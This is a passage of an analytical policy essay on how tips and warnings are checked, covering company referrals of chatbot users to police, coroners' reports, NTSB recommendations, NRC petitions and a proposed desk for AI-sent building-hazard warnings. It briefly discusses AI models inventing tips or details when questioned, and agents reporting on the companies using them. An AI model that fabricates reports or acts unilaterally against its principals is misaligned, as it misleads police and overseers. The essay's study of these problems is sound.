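Even an accurate tip can be useless if it lacks the information needed to act on it. NCMEC received more than a million AI-related reports in 2025, the vast majority from Amazon, which had scanned data collected for training AI models. Bloomberg reported that NCMEC could not act on Amazon's reports because they did not include the material's source. Amazon had also deliberately set its scanner to flag too much rather than too little.

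A human reviewer can still misread an image that software has flagged. In 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his toddler's infected genitals because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video appointment. Google's software flagged the photographs, a reviewer agreed, and Google reported him, as Kashmir Hill later described in The New York Times. The police searched his account and quickly concluded that he had committed no crime. They could read his messages about the appointment, but the reviewer hadn't known why he took the pictures. Google kept his account closed even after he sent the company the police report.

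### The Tumbler Ridge account

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, most of them at the local secondary school. The Wall Street Journal then revealed that OpenAI's software had flagged the attacker's ChatGPT conversations about gun violence in June 2025. About a dozen employees discussed the case, and some wanted to tell the Canadian police. OpenAI closed the account but did not refer the case to the police, because it had not found a credible and imminent plan to hurt anyone.

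After the shooting, OpenAI changed its rules. It told the Canadian government that a user might pose an imminent risk without typing the target, means and timing of an attack. It also said it would have referred the account under the new standard. OpenAI found that the attacker had opened a second account after the ban. Sam Altman, its chief executive, apologized to the town in April.

The case looks damning in hindsight, and some employees argued for a referral at the time. To judge the decision fairly, we would need to know how many other accounts OpenAI had closed for similar conversations, and how many of those users went on to hurt someone. We also can't tell whether a referral eight months before the attack would have prevented it. Police had already visited the attacker's home several times over mental-health concerns, and had once removed guns that they later returned to their owner.

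The earlier police visits are the best argument for a referral. Neither OpenAI's staff, who could see the conversations, nor the police, who knew about the guns, had both pieces of information. Suppose a flagged user has a 2% chance of planning an attack. If earlier police visits and seized guns are ten times as common among people who plan attacks as among other flagged users, they raise that chance to about 17%. A company that waits until it is fairly sure will hold back cases in which police records would have changed the assessment.

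### Where to set the threshold for a referral

An invented example shows what a company gives up by raising or lowering the threshold. In the example, 100 of a chatbot's 100 million users are planning to kill someone. Software flags 80 of them, along with one in every 10,000 of the other users, or about 10,000 people. Human reviewers then apply one of two standards to the flagged users. The strict standard requires a stated target, means and time, and passes 30% of the real cases and 0.5% of the false ones. The loose standard requires only signs of a serious intention, and passes 90% of the real cases and 5% of the false ones.

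| Standard | People referred | Planning a killing | Not planning one | Share of referrals that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 74 | 24 | 50 | 32% |
| Loose | 572 | 72 | 500 | 13% |

Referrals under the loose standard are wrong much more often, but they include three times as many of the people planning a killing. Switching from the strict standard to the loose one adds 48 correct referrals and 450 mistaken ones, or about nine innocent people for each additional real case. If police could prevent one in ten of the planned killings they hear about, the switch would save about five lives.

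Whether that is worth 450 mistaken referrals depends mostly on what the police do with them. If an officer checks a database and talks politely with the person at the door, most people would probably accept it. If armed officers break down doors, some of the 450 could get hurt, especially those in a mental-health crisis. The case for a low threshold is strongest where police can make a simple, quiet check first, as the Florida detectives did when they compared the chat logs with the former girlfriend's text messages.

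Alerting the police could also have harmful effects that are not in the table. People tell chatbots about violent fantasies, abusive partners and plots for novels, and some will stop if they think the police may read what they write. Those who wanted help would lose it, and those planning violence could move to a model that runs on their own computer, where no company would see what they typed. The hit rate would then fall for everybody. If every AI company lowered its threshold at once, police might also struggle to tell urgent cases from the rest, as child-protection officers already do.

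A company should probably refer more cases than OpenAI's old rule allowed, as long as it sends the conversation itself and the police check their records before visiting anyone. OpenAI's count of its referrals doesn't show whether the new rule is better, but police forces could find out by recording the outcome of each one and telling the company.

### What the police have to go on

| Report | Whom police can question | Error rate | What could separate an observation from an invention |
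|---|---|---|---|
| The Philadelphia tip | Nobody | Unknown | The record of the test, which Anthropic held |
| An AI agent's report on the company using it | Employees, who may be suspects | Unknown outside staged tests | The documents the agent read, if they are genuine |
| A company's referral of a user | The user and the company's reviewer | Unpublished | The conversation, which shows what the user typed but not whether they meant it |
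| An automated child-abuse tip | The account holder | Known only for some countries and years | The image, if police can open it, and the reason someone took it |

Police test a human witness's account by asking for more detail. A woman who says she saw a man on the corner can tell them what he was wearing and where she was standing, and officers can check whether the corner is visible from there. She also has some reason to tell the truth, because she may be prosecuted if she made it up.

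Asking an AI for more detail can make matters worse. If detectives had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 about the July tip, they would have reached a new session with no record of the old one. The model might have told them so, or it might have invented details such as a jacket colour and a time of night.

The record of the original session is much better evidence, because it shows what the model had been given when it wrote the tip. If a user had made threats, the record would contain them. In the Philadelphia case, it contained only a web page and an instruction to invent a task. But detectives would have had no reason to ask Anthropic for the record, because nothing in the tip identified the sender as an AI.

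## Procedures that would get an honest AI warning checked

The Philadelphia tip was unsigned, and the police did not have to answer it. Four existing procedures require organizations to reply to warnings, and their records show how much a duty to reply achieves by itself.

### Coroners' reports in England and Wales

Coroners are judges who investigate violent, unnatural and unexplained deaths. If an investigation leads a coroner to fear further deaths and believe that somebody should act, the coroner must send a "prevention of future deaths" report to a person or organization with the power to act. Under the Chief Coroner's guidance, *Reports to Prevent Future Deaths* (2026), the danger need not have contributed to the death under investigation. Relatives can ask for a report, but only a coroner can send one, so a tenant worried about her wall panels could not use this procedure.

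The recipient of a coroner's report has 56 days to reply. It must either describe what it has done or will do, with a timetable, or explain why it will do nothing. The coroner should try to address the report to someone senior enough to act, and leaves the choice of remedy to the recipient. A coroner cannot withdraw a report after sending it, even if it was based on a misunderstanding. The recipient points out the mistake in its reply, so the warning and the rebuttal both stay on the record.

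An organization that ignores a coroner's report faces no penalty, but since December 2024 the Chief Coroner, Alexia Durran, has published the names of those that have not replied, including BSI Group, which writes British product standards and certifies products. Her *Non-responses to Prevention of Future Death (PFD) reports* (2026) lists 25 reports with replies due in 2024, 12 in the first half of 2025, 9 in the second half and 3 in the first half of 2026. The publicity may explain the fall, but the lists can't show how many organizations meet the deadline, because they leave out those that replied late but before publication, and the *Prevention of Future Deaths Report Publication Process Flowchart* (2026) provides for removing a name once the reply arrives.

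Estimates of the response rate differ widely. Durran (2025), in *Report of the Chief Coroner to the Lord Chancellor*, counted 713 reports in 2024, of which 16 still lacked at least one reply. *Prevention of Future Death reports* (2026), an article by the law firm Clyde & Co, concludes that about 2% went unanswered and that the system is broadly effective. Researchers at the Preventable Deaths Tracker found no reply to 28% of the reports issued over about 12 years, and only partial replies to another 14%, according to Patient Safety Learning (2025). *Preventable deaths involving opioids in England and Wales, 2013–2022* found that fewer than half of recipients had replied or had their replies published. Durran asks coroners which replies they have received, while outside researchers rely largely on what her office publishes. Her figure is also more recent, so it is probably the better guide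 to whether organizations reply now.

It is harder to find out whether the replies lead to anything, because no official body follows them up. Durran argues that coroners should not follow up replies because they "are judges, not regulators". *Organisational learning, or organised irresponsibility?* (Baker, Norris and colleagues, 2023) studied 210 replies to reports about deaths related to mental health and found that they tended to be generic, to shift blame, or to cite existing policies that had not prevented the death. Citing an existing policy is much like answering a tenant's warning by sending the certificate. *Does Regulation 28 Prevent Future Deaths?* (Mitu, Elsayed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed eight studies and found that coroners raised similar concerns year after year.

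The best evidence on results comes from the Australian state of Victoria. Since 2009, public bodies there have had to answer coroners' recommendations within three months, and the coroners' court publishes the answers. Sutherland, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *What happens to coroners’ recommendations for improving public health and safety?*, asked organizations what they had done about 164 recommendations. The organizations had implemented 37%, had already taken the recommended action in 36% and had rejected 27%. Excluding the recommendations they had already acted on, they followed the coroner 57% of the time. These results are self-reported, and 41% of those invited did not complete the survey.

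For about half of the recommendations they implemented, the organizations said having to reply in public was an important reason. But a study from before the duty to reply found that Victorian organizations had fully or partly accepted 39% of recommendations. The two studies are not directly comparable, but they give no sign that the duty made a large difference.

### Tracked recommendations on transport safety

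The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and recommends changes, but it cannot order anyone to make them. When the NTSB sends a recommendation to the Department of Transportation, US law gives the department 90 days to say whether it will adopt it in full, in part or not at all, and to give reasons for refusing. Only the NTSB can start this process, and the deadline does not apply to airlines or manufacturers.

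The NTSB judges each reply to a recommendation and gives the recommendation a public status, so a recipient can't close the case just by replying. For example, it uses "Open--Unacceptable Response" when a recipient disagrees without persuading the board or acts too slowly, according to the NTSB's definitions. In 2025 it issued 131 recommendations, closed 67 as acceptable and closed 9 as unacceptable, according to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendations*. The page cites better inspection criteria in the maintenance guidance for the DHC-3, a small passenger plane, as an example of a result. The acceptance rate was between 80% and 83% in every year from 1988 to 2008, according to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009).

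These figures look much better than the coroners', but the NTSB grades the outcomes itself. It also makes few recommendations, usually after long expert investigations, whereas an AI agent could write as many in an hour. We can't tell how much of the NTSB's success comes from tracking the replies.

Tracking also doesn't guarantee action. InvestigateTV's *Up in the Air* analyzed 25 years of recommendations to the Federal Aviation Administration. Nearly 25% ended in what the NTSB considered unacceptable action or were replaced by a new recommendation after a later crash. A midair collision near Washington killed 67 people in January 2025, and the NTSB made 50 recommendations a year later. Six months after that, in *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*, Homendy (2026) was still insisting that recipients implement all of them.

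### Petitions to the nuclear regulator

Anyone can use a rule called 10 CFR 2.206 to ask the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to act against a nuclear plant or another licence holder. Petitioners must give facts that support the request, but they do not need a special form or legal standing (a personal stake that a court would recognize). A board of NRC staff decides whether to accept the petition, and the petitioner can address the board. If the board accepts it, a senior official must issue a written decision with reasons, but the NRC does not have to do what the petitioner asks. The NRC's target times for these stages total 255 days, plus a period for comments.

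In *Commission Briefing 10 CFR 2.206 Process*, Ginsberg (2018), general counsel of the nuclear industry's trade association, counted 412 petitions since 1975. The NRC had granted 95 at least in part and taken some action on another 51 that it denied, 35% in total. But the NRC Licensing Board's *Memorandum and Order* (2012) reviewed an earlier staff list of 142 cases of action among 387 decisions and found that in many, if not most, the action was plainly not substantive. Staff had granted only two petitions in full, and in one of those the NRC had simply told a company to file a report.

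The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's 10 CFR 2.206 Petition Review Process* (2017) found that none of the 38 petitions filed in four recent years had led to an order, although some staff had spent more than 150 hours on a single petition. Ginsberg reasonably objects that an order is the most extreme remedy and that petitions often raise problems the NRC is already dealing with. Nobody has counted how many of the 266 petitions that led to no action described real hazards, so the low success rate doesn't show that the NRC was wrong to refuse them.

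The petitioners' complaint about who decides is stronger. Some told the auditors that the NRC could not judge their petitions objectively because the reviewers had made the decisions being challenged. After the inspector general investigated concerns about gas pipelines at the Indian Point nuclear plant, a team of experts recommended independent reviews. In the NRC's *2.206 Petition Review Process* (2020), staff proposed choosing reviewers who had not made the earlier decision, where possible. Those who had made it would still provide history and technical advice. The experts also wanted the NRC to accept any petition that needed detailed analysis, and to document that analysis rigorously. Otherwise, staff could in effect rule on a hazard while deciding whether to accept the petition, without properly recording their reasons.

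### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act covers software and connected devices sold in the EU, but only part of it applies so far. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to tell the authorities when they learn that attackers are exploiting a flaw in a product or that a severe incident has affected its security. They must send an early warning within 24 hours and a full notification within 72. For an exploited flaw, they must also send a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*. The full product rules apply from December 2027, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). Manufacturers will then have to repair flaws without delay, provide a contact address for reports and follow a policy on coordinated disclosure.

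In practice anyone can trigger the current duty. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* (2026) points out that a customer complaint or media report starts the reporting deadline running, just as any other source would. An email from an AI agent presumably could too, but only if it revealed a real attack, since the duty excludes routine bugs (TechTarget, 2026). Few of the AI reports sent to curl would have qualified. Under this duty, the manufacturer reports to the authorities and doesn't owe the sender an answer.

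The duty has applied for less than three months, so it is too early to tell whether it speeds up repairs. Addleshaw Goddard advises companies to define what counts as becoming aware and who decides. A company that would rather not know could give that decision to someone who is hard to convince.

### Eight parts of a procedure for AI warnings

None of these procedures would have helped the tenant much, even though a laboratory test would have cost only $10,000. A better procedure would get that test done. Suppose a city, regulator or insurer sets up a small office (the "desk") to receive warnings about certified buildings. The desk follows eight rules, each of which addresses a failure described earlier.

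| Part | Failure it addresses | Main cost | Who could abuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified sender and a named responsible person | Nobody can question the sender | An hour or two of that person's time | A company that pays someone to sign warnings unread |
| Minimum evidence | Warnings too vague to check, or invented | The sender's preparation | A recipient that demands proof of the hazard |
| Published record of accuracy | Recipients cannot tell good senders from bad | Logging every outcome | A sender that pads its record with trivial hazards |
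| Limit or deposit | More warnings than anyone can check | Some true warnings go unsent | A sender that uses many names |
| Triage by someone new | Assessors judge their own work | A few hours of an expert's time | An expert who wants work from the recipient |
| Funded deciding check | The recipient pays for a test that mainly protects others | $10,000 in the panel example | A rival that wants to cause delay |
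| Dated, reasoned reply | Silence, or an answer to another question | A few hours | A recipient that sends stock wording |
| One appeal | A mistaken reply closes the case | Another expert's time, and perhaps another test | A sender that never accepts an answer |

The named person is there to answer questions. A name may do little to persuade the recipient, since the choice of sender made only a small difference in the German privacy trial. The person must keep the full record of the AI session, including its instructions and the documents the AI read, because a new session of the same model might invent an explanation for the warning. Signatures can become a formality, as they did at Wang Fuk Court, so the desk should telephone some of the signers and ask them to explain the warning.

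Outsiders can rarely prove a hazard in a building as conclusively as they can prove a software bug by supplying code that reproduces it. The sender should instead have to say where the hazard is, what the AI observed and what it inferred, why the certificate does not settle the matter, and which test would settle it. The desk should not also demand proof that the panels would burn before ordering that test. NASA made this mistake with Columbia, when managers expected engineers to show that the shuttle was unsafe before getting the images they needed to assess the damage.

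The desk should keep the accuracy record, rather than the sender or the recipient. It should list each warning by type and severity, with the result of any check, so that a hundred correct warnings about missing labels do not make a sender look reliable about fire risks. Unchecked warnings should not count for or against the sender.

In the earlier example, the desk returned the deposit only if a check found the hazard. That rule would discourage too many AI warnings that are worth checking. Suppose 15% of a sender's warnings turn out to be right. With a $500 deposit, the sender would lose an average of $425 on each honest warning, even though a 15% chance of dangerous panels is 60 times the chance that justifies a test. The desk should instead return the deposit whenever the sender's factual claims are accurate, even if the panels pass. The sender would then lose money for making up facts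 or reporting them carelessly, but not for raising a reasonable concern that proves wrong.

A deposit with that rule does little to reduce accurate but unimportant warnings, so the desk also needs to limit how many warnings each sender can have open. A new AI sender might be allowed three at once, and more as its record improves. The limit should apply to the company behind the AI rather than to individual accounts, because people banned by the curl project opened new accounts.

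A landlord has an incentive to refuse a test when tenants would bear most of the losses from a fire. The fund corrects this by charging every certified site, whether or not anyone complains, so a landlord saves no money by discouraging letters. The desk chooses and pays the laboratory, as the researchers did with auditors in Gujarat.

The landlord's reply must give the date, the result of the check, where the samples came from and the name of the person responsible. It must not describe the whole building as safe just because a few samples passed. The triage expert then marks the reply as acceptable or unacceptable, as the NTSB does, and the mark is public. The sender may appeal only once, to a different expert, so that disputes over the same decision don't continue indefinitely.

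### One warning from start to finish

Suppose a company runs an AI agent that reads the building documents a city publishes. The agent notices that the fire certificate for a 12-storey block lists one type of wall panel, but a delivery note for floors 10 to 12 lists another. The desk has checked some of the company's earlier warnings of this kind, and six of the last 40 it checked (15%) revealed a real hazard.

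| Day | What happens | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | An engineer at the company compares the documents for two hours, signs the warning and pays the $500 deposit | $200 |
| 1 | The desk confirms who sent it and that it names a place, a reason and a test | $20 |
| 4 | An outside fire engineer learns from the certifying laboratory that it never tested the other panel, and orders a burn test | $450 |
| 14 | Another laboratory burns five pieces, and all pass | $10,000 |
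| 18 | The landlord replies that the panels passed, and lists where each piece came from | $300 |
| 22 | The company appeals because all five pieces came from floors 8 and 9, and a second engineer agrees | $450 |
| 32 | The laboratory burns five pieces from floors 10 to 12, and four fail | $10,000 |
| 35 | The landlord sends a new reply, closes the site and arranges to replace the panels | $300 |

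The procedure takes 35 days and costs $21,720, excluding the deposit, which the company gets back. Closing the site costs another $1 million, but the fire would have cost $5 million. The appeal succeeds because the landlord had to say where the samples came from. If the landlord had replied only that "the panels passed", that would have been accurate, but the dangerous panels would have stayed in place.

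Most warnings would cost less to resolve. Without an appeal, this one would have cost $10,970, including the first test. If 15% of such warnings are right, finding each hazard costs about $73,000. The procedure would be worth using for any warning with more than a 0.27% chance of being right, barely above the 0.25% that justifies the test alone. If the agent had invented the delivery note, the engineer should have noticed on the first day. If she had signed anyway, the outside engineer would have asked the contractor for the original. Checking the warning would then have cost $670, and the company would have lost its deposit.

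The deadlines matter too. If dangerous panels cause a fire once in 20 years on average, a 15% chance that a building has them means an expected fire loss of about $100 per day of waiting. That is too little to justify closing the building during the laboratory test. But over the 255 days that the NRC allows itself, the expected loss is about $26,000, more than twice the price of a test. If a hazard could kill people within days, the desk should telephone the fire service immediately.

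The main risk to the budget is the number of warnings. In the earlier example, tenants at 1,000 certified sites sent 34 warnings. Handling all of them would cost about $373,000, or $373 a site. If AI senders raised the number to 300 without finding more hazards, the cost would reach $3.3 million. That would still be worth paying on average, since catching the four real hazards would save $16 million, but a desk with $500,000 could handle only 45 warnings. It would have to choose them by the strength of their evidence and the senders' records.

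### Honest senders without standing

Rules that stop careless senders will also stop some careful ones. A tenant has no record of accuracy and may not have $500 or know what test to ask for. An employee may be too frightened to give her name. A public record of accuracy could also deter people who are afraid of being wrong, as Joshua Rogers was.

People who live or work in a building should therefore be exempt from the deposit, the limit and the need for a record. If a tenant's letter does not meet the evidence standard, desk staff should call her and help fill the gaps before rejecting it. They can verify an employee's identity without revealing it to the employer.

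The NRC received fewer than ten petitions a year on average, which suggests that a procedure can stay open to everyone without being overwhelmed. But people had to write those petitions, and few have the patience. AI companies could also avoid the deposit by recruiting tenants to sign their letters. The desk could treat letters that rely on the same documents as one warning, which would also stop duplicates from using up the budget.

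An AI agent acting alone would still need its developer or a resident to sign its warning. If both refused, the warning would never reach the desk. This would exclude some true warnings, though nobody knows how many.

The desk could look for mistakes by testing a random sample of the buildings whose warnings it rejected, but this would reveal only a very bad filter. If 100 such tests, costing $1 million, found no hazards, the true hazard rate among rejected warnings could still be as high as 3%, about 11 times the level at which a warning is worth handling.

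### Replies that become paperwork

Mandatory replies do largely turn into paperwork when a procedure requires only a reply. Baker and colleagues found generic answers, and acceptance in Victoria was about the same with a duty to reply as without one. Replies can also be expensive. In Sutherland and colleagues' survey, most organizations spent less than A$20,000 preparing a reply, but one spent more than A$100,000. An organization could easily spend more explaining why a test was unnecessary than running it.

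The desk pays for the test before the landlord replies. The landlord can still write a bland letter, but it must include the laboratory's results, and someone else decides whether the letter deals with them. Landlords must reply only to warnings that pass triage, so a flood of bad ones would not keep their staff busy writing letters.

The evidence for this answer is indirect, because the Gujarat trial tested auditors' reports rather than replies to warnings. The NTSB's record suggests that having outsiders judge the replies might help, but also that a determined recipient can refuse to act for years. The desk would need the power to order a repair, or the support of a regulator willing to order one. Otherwise, a landlord could accept the laboratory's results and still leave the panels up.

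### What nobody has tried with AI senders

No one has tried the whole procedure with any kind of sender. Software projects have tested some parts in practice on AI-generated reports: named senders, minimum evidence and, informally, a record of accuracy. One of these projects, curl, never tried requiring a deposit.

Sender verification is the only part with much of a track record outside software, because AI companies and online services identify themselves when they report users to the police or child-protection agencies. There is no public record of anyone outside software applying the other seven parts to warnings sent by AIs. A shared fund for checks and an enforceable duty to answer an AI's warning seem to be untried even in software.

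An insurer with several hundred certified buildings could run a trial in which it sends a randomly chosen half of the AI warnings it receives through the desk and passes the rest to landlords as usual. After 60 days, it would pay an independent laboratory to test every building that neither the desk nor the landlord had tested properly. These tests would protect tenants in both groups and show how many real hazards each method had missed.
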